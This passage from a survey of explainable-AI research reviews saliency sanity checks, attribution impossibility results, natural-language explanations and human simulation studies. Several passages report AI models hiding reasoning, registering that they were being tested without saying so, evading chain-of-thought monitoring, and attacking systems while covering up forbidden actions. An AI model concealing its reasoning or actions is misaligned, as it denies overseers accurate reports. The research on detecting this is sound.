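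Adebayo and colleagues showed how edges can appear in a saliency map even without training. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same across a plain area of sky, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at the edge of a wing, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. They thought something similar might happen in deeper networks.

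Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. A method that scattered a network's weights over the picture in an arbitrary order would pass, since its output would change with the weights. Failing is more informative, but Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the task may cause the failure. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A random network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network should respond to it. The two heatmaps then match even if the method works perfectly.

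They therefore built tasks in which they knew what the heatmap should show. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image of a digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them, the espresso in this case, determined the label. On these tasks, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps clearly differed from the maps they produced for a random network.

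Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation. Their evidence is example heatmaps they judged by eye, but it does show that Guided Backpropagation is sometimes sensitive to what a network has learned. This doesn't help a user with an ordinary photograph of a single centred object, because the Guided Backpropagation map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

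### Similar inputs, different heatmaps

A doctor who looks at two almost identical scans with the same diagnosis would expect similar explanations. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested whether explanations stay similar, using 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They raised or lowered every pixel at random by the same amount, which was too small for a person to notice. On average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, though Integrated Gradients was the most stable. People can also deliberately alter an image so that the heatmap highlights an irrelevant area while the prediction stays the same.

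The random changes mostly affected individual pixels and left the heatmap's overall shape roughly intact. A user who looks only at the general region may not notice them, but they are a bigger concern for anyone who interprets particular pixels.

Ghorbani and colleagues suggested that the network, rather than the gradient method, may be responsible when a tiny change to an image alters its gradient map. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its map would stay the same. A deep ReLU network consists of a huge number of linear pieces, and a tiny change to the image can move it into a piece with a quite different gradient. The map may be correct for both images because the network responds differently to small changes in each. Both explanations are faithful by the usual definition, but a person can't safely apply what one shows to the next case.

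Kindermans and colleagues kept the picture the same and changed only how the software encodes it. They trained a network on digits in which black was 0 and white was 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made black −1 and white 0, and adjusted the network to compensate. If a unit in the first layer computes w·x + b and the input becomes x + m, changing the constant to b − w·m gives

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b.

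The two networks have the same weights and gradients, and they give the same answer for every image. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation also gave identical heatmaps for both networks, so Guided Backpropagation passes this test despite failing the randomization test. Gradient times input gave different heatmaps. It always scores black pixels 0 in the first encoding and white pixels 0 in the second, so in the second the entire score goes to the background and none to the digit.

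Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was a black image in both encodings but failed when it was an image of zeros. That failure is less alarming than it sounds, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, so the two sets of scores compare the input with different images. But someone who sees only the finished heatmap may not know which baseline the software used. When the shift varied from pixel to pixel in a chequered pattern, the method failed even with the black baseline, and the pattern appeared in the heatmap.

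### When methods disagree

Users have no correct explanation to check against, so they might run several methods and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. Almost all ignored differences in the size of the scores, because LIME and SHAP measure different things.

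Krishna and colleagues then measured how much six methods disagreed. One of their measures, rank agreement, is the share of the top k features that appear in the same position in both explanations. If one method ranks a defendant's top three features as age, prior crimes and sex, and another ranks them as age, sex and prior crimes, the two methods share all three features, but their rank agreement is 1/3 because only age is in the same position in both.

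For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of explanation methods. Agreement on images depended heavily on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both score superpixels, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

Some of this disagreement is expected. In a network that predicted a defendant's risk score from seven facts, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the inputs, while the second divides the output among the inputs, so both can be right. This doesn't explain every disagreement, and a user who needs an answer about one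 loan may not know what each method measures.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people from universities and companies, most of whom had used explanation methods, and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

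*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations reflect what the network computed, because some methods perform nearly the same calculation.

### A proof that scores can mislead

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked what a user can safely conclude from a score in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024). Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity here means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

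A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Take an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, and compare three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Output at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily: x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls: 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes its score at 1 − 0 = 1 in all three cases. But a small increase in the feature raises the output of the first model, lowers that of the second and has no effect on the third, so nobody could tell the models apart from the score. By linearity, the same problem occurs when the feature is one of many in a model that adds up a separate function of each feature.

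The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a few straight segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, since a ReLU network computes a function made of straight segments.

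Now suppose a user looks at the score and decides whether the model behaves in one way or another near the input, for instance whether its output rises or falls with income. Let p be the user's chance of being right in the worst case when the output rises, and q the same when it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

p + q ≤ 1.

No rule for interpreting a feature's score can guarantee better results than guessing. A positive score doesn't mean increasing the feature will increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean the feature has no effect. This limit applies to an applicant who wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, and to a developer who wants to know whether a classifier responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

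The plain gradient avoids this result because it doesn't depend on a baseline. In the example, it is 0.5, −1 and 0 for the three models, which gives the right answer each time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always gives the right answer for small enough changes, but it may be wrong for larger ones.

A worst-case theorem does not show whether trained networks behave like the second and third models. If the model is known to be linear, for example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients identify the direction correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on eight standard data sets. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the scores had predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could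 do better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing. The image tests changed single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about whether a heatmap marks the right region.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which only one group of features is correlated. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features instead of single ones.

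Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model many times to answer it. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark can alter the watermark in a set of X-rays and see whether the predictions change. This tests the model's behaviour directly, as long as the altered X-rays still look realistic.

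## Why was a faithful explanation hard to understand?

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still be useless to its reader. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) distinguished an explanation's interpretability, roughly how comprehensible it is, from its completeness, roughly how faithful it is. Completeness in this sense has little to do with the axiom of the same name. A more complete explanation lets someone anticipate what the system will do in more situations. Gilpin and colleagues argued that it is hard to achieve both interpretability and completeness, because the most accurate explanations are difficult to read and the most readable ones often have little predictive power.

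Explanations of a neural network range from the full list of its weights, which is exact but unreadable, to a fluent sentence that anyone can read but that may be untrue.

### Every weight on the page

A network's owner can explain it completely by printing all its weights and operations. But by Gilpin and colleagues' count, ResNet performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture, far too many for anyone to follow.

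Length makes a faithful explanation harder to understand, but even a short one can be hard. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks small enough to print on one page, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that researchers at Hilton's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into another with 432 weights, which a person can read in a few minutes, and failed to fully understand it. Their standard is strict, because the explanation must show from the network's structure how accurate the network will be, without running it on examples. A rough idea of what the network does would be easier to get.

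One difficulty is that a weight can be large without doing anything useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that even after researchers have separated the features that share neurons, some connections may join features that never occur together in real text. Such a connection suggests a mechanism but is irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour, so a reader who takes it seriously will be misled even though the weight is correct.

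### Reasons written to sound right

Some researchers trained networks to explain their decisions in sentences. In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues built a system that named the species of a bird in a photograph and then gave a reason, such as the bird's long white neck and red eye. A text generator wrote the reason using information about the image and the predicted species. It learned from people's descriptions of bird photographs and received an extra reward when its own sentences identified the species.

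The main part of the training minimised

−Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, image, species),

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the human sentence. The result is low when the generator gives a high probability to the words that the person chose. Now suppose two classifiers both correctly recognise a western grebe, one by its red eye and the other by the water behind it. The human sentence mentions the red eye, so training pushes both generators towards "red eye", although this is the real reason for only one of them. Nothing in the formula depends on which part of the image the classifier used. Training on human reasons therefore rewards plausibility, and any faithfulness is a matter of luck.

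Hendricks and colleagues said openly that they aimed to justify the network's answer with evidence compatible with it, not to report how the network had reached it. In a 2018 follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations*, they acknowledged that such systems may mention features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to text. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and people wrote reasons for the labels of about 570,000 pairs of sentences. One network chose the label first and then wrote a reason. When the researchers checked 100 cases in which the label was right, only about 35 per cent of the reasons were correct. Another design wrote the reason first and chose the label from the reason alone. This raised the share of correct reasons to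 up to 64 per cent but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. It also made the label depend on the written reason, but the network may still have arrived at that reason in a way that the reason does not mention.

Testing explanations on people can favour simple explanations over faithful ones. Gilpin and colleagues cited a 2017 warning by Bernease Herman that people who judge explanations are strongly biased towards simpler descriptions, so researchers who rely on their judgements may end up with persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Gilpin and colleagues considered it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users could not understand its limitations. They recommended letting users ask for more detail, and judging a method by how it performs at every level of detail, from the simplest explanation to the most complete.

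Large language models now commonly write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text has a similar weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Newer models also depend less on writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

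*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that ties explanations to the network's internal state instead of to human reasons. One language model turns a list of activations into a description, a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone, and training rewards a close match. A sensible-sounding sentence is therefore rewarded only if it helps the second model. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model had registered that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. But the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods.

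### What a short explanation leaves out

Most explanations fall between the two extremes. They describe the model accurately but incompletely. Suppose a classifier of film reviews adds up a score for each of 50 words and calls the review favourable if the total is above zero. Five words contribute +0.18 each and the other 45 contribute −0.03 each. The software displays the five words with the largest scores, as LIME and similar tools often do.

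The five displayed words all have positive scores, which sum to +0.90, so the display looks like strong evidence for a favourable review. But the 45 hidden words sum to −1.35, so the total is −0.45 and the model predicts a hostile review. Every displayed score is correct, and the five words are the most important ones. Showing more words helps slowly, since the visible total is still +0.60 with 15 words and turns negative only when at least 36 of the 50 are shown. An extra line, "45 other words: −1.35", would solve the problem and take almost no time to read, although it wouldn't show what those words had in common.

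In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished two ways a simple explanation can fall short. Soundness is how true each part of the explanation is ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness, in their narrower sense, is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). The display of five words is sound but incomplete.

The researchers tested explanations that varied in soundness and completeness on 17 people without a background in computer science, using a system that recommended music. The system found artists by comparing each person's tastes with those of 200,000 listeners, then chose songs with a collection of 100 decision trees. The most sound explanation of a song showed a sample of the actual trees. A less sound one showed a single tree fitted to imitate them, and the least sound showed a tree that used just one feature,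 such as loudness. To make an explanation more complete, the researchers added a flow chart of the whole process and showed more of the listeners with similar tastes. After each song, they asked participants why the system had recommended it and scored each person's correct and incorrect statements on a scale from 0 to 10.

In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, the group with the most sound (truthful) and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores, while most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium version to work best and the fullest, most truthful explanations to overload people. People whose explanations were sound but incomplete also did badly. They concentrated on the complicated trees and had trouble making sense of them. Those whose explanations were complete but unsound understood more, but trusted the explanations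 least. One of them could not see why the system kept returning to loudness and ignoring everything else.

These results are suggestive at best, because each group had only four or five people. Unlike a loan officer, the participants had a researcher beside them and up to two hours. Even so, nobody scored above 8.4. Every participant at some point assumed the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs.

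The amount of information in an explanation may matter less than its form. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues gave people sets of if-then rules about the food and medicine of imaginary aliens. Participants had to work out the output of the rules, check a proposed output, or decide whether a change in the input would alter it. The rule sets varied in length, in how many new concepts they defined and in how often they repeated the same terms. New concepts slowed people down most clearly, length had a smaller effect and repetition mattered least. Accuracy varied much less than speed. TREPAN's inventors had measured comprehensibility by counting the nodes in a decision tree, which would miss the effect of new concepts, the most important of the three.

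### Reading more than the explanation contains

In the film-review example, a reader goes wrong by assuming that the display covers everything that matters. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues measured how often people make mistakes of this kind. They used two models that predicted whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease. Both were simple enough to explain exactly, so an unfaithful explanation could not be the reason for a participant's wrong answer. One model converted a weighted sum of seven medical measurements into a probability, and the other was a decision tree that used three measurements.

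Two hundred people in Britain, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, saw four explanations of one of the models:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall;
- a map of how one person's prediction would change as two measurements varied;
- a counterfactual explanation, which gave new values for two measurements that would have led to a low-risk prediction;
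- the model itself, as a tree or as an equation with its weights.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false, but not the other. For example, the bar chart shows that a measurement matters but not in which direction, so no one can infer from it whether a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk.

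When a statement could be judged from the explanation, 85 per cent of people answered correctly for the map, 68 per cent for the bar chart, 53 per cent for the counterfactual explanation and 50 per cent for the model itself. They were much worse at recognising when an explanation did not give them enough information to judge a statement. The best result was 39 per cent, for the counterfactual explanation, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three answers. People who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were also more confident than those who recognised that they could not.

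Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to misread explanations that are easy to understand. Their data support this when the map and the bar chart are compared with the counterfactual explanation, but less so when they are compared with the model itself. People found the model the hardest of the four explanations to understand, but they were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the map or the bar chart. Each explanation also had its own statements, so some of the differences may come from the questions. There is better support for the more general finding that, for all four explanations, people were significantly worse at recognising missing information than at understanding what was there.

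### How much did correctness help?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand a model better when its heatmaps are more faithful. Earlier studies had either compared different explanation methods, which also differ in appearance and complexity, or compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. This study varied only correctness, in four steps.

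In one study, researchers showed 200 people with university degrees a series of wavy curves and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each curve in class A or class B. Every curve contained an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B) that took up 15 per cent of its length. The rest of the curve rose and fell by similar amounts, so the added part was hard to find by eye. A heatmap over the curve marked where the added part was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. For one group, the marked region matched the true one exactly. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped with the true region. They used no real network and fixed the AI's answers in advance, so they knew exactly how correct each heatmap was.

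Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback (forward simulation), and guessing would be right half the time. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
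| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

People were clearly less accurate with heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with anything from no loss of accuracy to a loss of almost 15 percentage points. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70 and 55 per cent, since people were already close to guessing at 70. Improving a method from 55 to 70 per cent would therefore make its explanations more faithful without helping users. It is unclear where existing methods would fall on this scale.

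The averages combine very different individual results. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others were close to guessing. Fewer people succeeded with less correct heatmaps, and nobody got more than 15 right when the heatmaps were 70 or 55 per cent correct. Baer and colleagues could not explain why so many people failed with a perfect heatmap. Some seem to have looked only at the heatmap. When asked about the pattern, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighted areas, not the curve underneath.

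Some people also learned to predict the AI's answers without correctly describing its rule. Of the 23 who succeeded at predicting in the group with perfect heatmaps, 12 named peaks and valleys, nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned the rule but been unable to put it into words, because an abstract curve is hard to describe. Asking people whether they understood could not replace testing them. In the 55 per cent group, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent in the group with perfect heatmaps.

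The study had no group without heatmaps, so its results don't show whether the poor heatmaps were useless or harmful. Its rule was much simpler than anything a deep network computes. That makes the low scores more worrying, because someone with a correct heatmap of a real classifier also has to work out what in the marked area affected the network's output.

### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that relying on post-hoc explanations for important decisions was a mistake. Her reason was that such an explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the reader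 doesn't know which one.

She also denied that accuracy requires an unreadable model, at least for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance one is simple. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending that can use more than a hundred facts about a defendant. Three short rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate on data from Florida. A defendant could check those few facts for errors, which is much harder with a secret formula and a long questionnaire.

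One reply to Rudin's argument is that it is weakest for images, where deep networks perform especially well. A pixel has no clear meaning, and a short list of rules about pixels would not recognise a bird. Rudin accepted that images need a different approach and pointed to ProtoPNet, which her group had helped to develop. However, the pictures ProtoPNet displays do not fully explain the comparisons it makes.

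Another reply is that people may not understand a readable model. Lipton had already made this point about very deep trees and long sums, but it seems to apply to small models too. In the experiment with medical measurements, people who saw the whole model answered only half of the questions about it correctly. Xuan and colleagues also cite a study of public-policy tasks in which a black-box model was as explainable to people as a linear regression or a decision tree, possibly because the readable models gave them too much information. In experiments on apartment prices, a transparent model did not help people catch its mistakes.

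These replies concern how well people understand a model at first sight, and most of the participants were lay people. Rudin's argument holds up better for auditors or defendants' lawyers, who have time and a reason to check. They can correct a misunderstanding of a readable model by looking at it again, but they may understand a post-hoc explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the decision.

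### The retreat from complete explanation

Another approach, mechanistic interpretability, was to keep the deep network and work out its mechanisms in full. In December 2026, Lindsey gave several reasons why Anthropic's team had moved away from this aim over the past year, towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better. Partial explanations also had urgent uses. Claude and other AI models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what had led to this. The company also needed monitors that inspected models' internal activity directly, as models did more of their reasoning without writing it down.

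A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them.

Some researchers think the original goal is still achievable. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early Inception network were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. He presents his argument as a working hypothesis, and believes that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models.

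An interpretation that looks clear still needs a test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that heatmaps, sparse autoencoders and even methods that intervene on a network's internal activity can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every explanation against a specific alternative and stating how uncertain the explanation is.

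## Could people predict a model's output after seeing explanations?

Forward simulation tests whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an altered version of the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested asking people to choose the alteration themselves, but predictions are easier to collect and mark.

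Prediction is a stricter test than asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them. Colin, Fel and colleagues point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) that liking an explanation doesn't make anyone better at predicting the model. People learn the wrong rules from an unfaithful explanation and no rules from an incomprehensible one, so either should lead to bad predictions. Good predictions are harder to interpret, because people may pick up patterns in a model's outputs just from seeing them. Some participants who predicted well in Baer and colleagues' experiment couldn't describe the rule behind the answers.

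### Faults in the early tests

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, criticised the design of earlier simulation tests because several showed people an explanation of the same case they had to predict. LIME displays a predicted probability along with its weights, so a participant could copy the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another.

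Many studies also had no control group that saw the same cases without explanations. People learn something about a model from its outputs alone, so without this group researchers may credit the explanations with what people learned from the outputs.

Participants can also score well by giving the true answer. If a model classifies 90 of 100 photographs of cats and dogs correctly, anyone who can tell a cat from a dog will predict 90 of its outputs. They will miss only the 10 errors, which are the cases where an explanation would be most useful. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so giving the true answer would score only 50 per cent. They also required a prediction for every case. An earlier test of anchors let participants skip cases, which favoured rules that are reliable but cover few cases.

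*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) included a control group that saw no explanations, although Hase and Bansal wrote that no earlier study had done so. It collected 28,000 responses from 280 online workers about a network that answers questions about photographs. Workers who had to predict the network's exact answer, out of 1,000 possible ones, were right 21.27 per cent of the time. Others first made predictions for 50 practice cases and saw the network's answer after each one. They were right 51.11 per cent of the time on new cases, partly because they noticed patterns, such as the network answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed.

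Adding a Grad-CAM heatmap, the network's attention weights or a chart of its confidence made no statistically significant difference to how accurately workers predicted its output, even when they saw the explanation for the case they were predicting. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found a small benefit from heatmaps. The researchers asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of these examples. Accuracy was 60.7 per cent with heatmaps and 55.1 per cent without. However, the network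 had reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs, so someone who always answered yes would have scored 71 per cent.

Participants expected the network to be right more often than it was. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4 per cent of its correct detections, but only 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of its misses. The heatmaps did affect what people noticed, as those who saw them mentioned more parts of the animal, such as legs, and fewer general properties, such as colour. A heatmap can't mark the contrast or lighting of a whole photograph, so it may distract people from these properties when they cause an error.

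### Five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates, each of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks for two tasks. One was to classify sentences from film reviews as favourable or hostile, and the other was to judge from a few personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

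- LIME, with the five most important features and their weights;
- anchors;
- prototypes, from a network that gives each case the class of the most similar stored case, and displays that case;
- a series of edits that would take the input across the decision boundary and change the prediction;
- a composite of the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for up to 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an altered version of each case, first without and then with an explanation of the original. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first round to the second, in percentage points. The last two columns regroup the responses by type of test.

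| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations (%) | 62.67 | 70.74 | 69.71 | 63.13 |
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchors | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototypes | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

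Only LIME on incomes and prototypes in the counterfactual test produced statistically significant changes, and their 95 per cent intervals were wide, at about 2 to 20 points for LIME and 1 to 18 for prototypes. With 20 comparisons, about one should look significant by chance even if no explanation helps. Colin and colleagues add that students always predicted the same cases without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. On the other hand, students couldn't look back at the explained cases during the forward test, and some said they had trouble remembering them. The study is too small to rule out modest benefits from the other methods.

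In one counterfactual case, the network classified the original review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as favourable. LIME gave high weights to "funny" and "moment". The altered review replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept both of those words, which suggested that the prediction would stay the same. With LIME or prototypes, five of six responses were correct, up from three of six.

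Another review called a film "bittersweet" and was also classified as favourable. In the altered version, this word became "teary", two other words changed, and the prediction switched to unfavourable. The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the altered version. LIME had given all five of its words tiny weights, so the students had no reason to expect that changing three of them would matter. Only seven of 13 responses were correct. An anchor gives conditions that are *sufficient* for a prediction, but to predict the effect of a change, the students needed to know which words were *necessary*.

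Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the network had given its output. LIME and the composite had the highest average ratings on both data sets, although the composite barely improved accuracy on the income data. A high rating also didn't predict a correct answer on the same case. For film reviews, one extra point on the scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range doesn't rule out a connection, but it makes ratings a poor substitute for testing whether people can predict the output.

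### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, recruiting 1,150 online workers and analysing the answers of about 240 in each of three tasks. Each person saw one kind of heatmap or none, which avoids the problem of practice. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. The new images had no heatmaps, but people could look back at the earlier ones. The measure of usefulness is a ratio:

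usefulness = (accuracy after training with explanations) / (accuracy after training without them).

In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the backgrounds of the images. People who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its outputs with an average accuracy of 82.5 per cent over the three rounds, against 61.6 per cent for people who had seen none. For the second task, Colin and colleagues chose leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third task used ResNet-50 and two ImageNet classes that it often confuses, the kit fox and the red fox. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the network's outputs were wrong.

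| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped people predict the network's output on huskies and wolves. The benefits were smaller on leaves, where only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no heatmap. Grad-CAM may no longer have been the best method there because the veins and edges of a leaf are too fine for its coarse grid. No method helped people predict when the network would confuse foxes.

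The control was a heatmap of the parts of an image that attract the human eye, computed without the network. If heatmaps helped only by making people pay more attention, this one should have helped too, but it had almost no effect. Colin and colleagues concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their figures only partly support this, since the control group did slightly worse than the group without heatmaps on two tasks and slightly better on the third.

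They also checked whether more faithful heatmaps were more useful. Faithfulness scores from a pixel-deletion test did not predict usefulness, and some of the least useful methods for huskies and leaves had among the best scores. One possible reason is that deletion tests are unreliable. Another is that people can't learn a general rule from a heatmap they can't read, however accurate it is. In the husky task, the most useful heatmaps were the simplest, meaning those that compressed to the smallest files. The experiment can't separate these two reasons, but either way, a developer who chooses a method by its deletion score can't be sure it will help users.

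### Predicting what activates a neuron

Researchers have also used forward simulation to test feature visualizations, the artificial images that strongly activate a unit inside a network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine with the opposite effect. Participants then predicted which of two new photographs would activate the feature map more.

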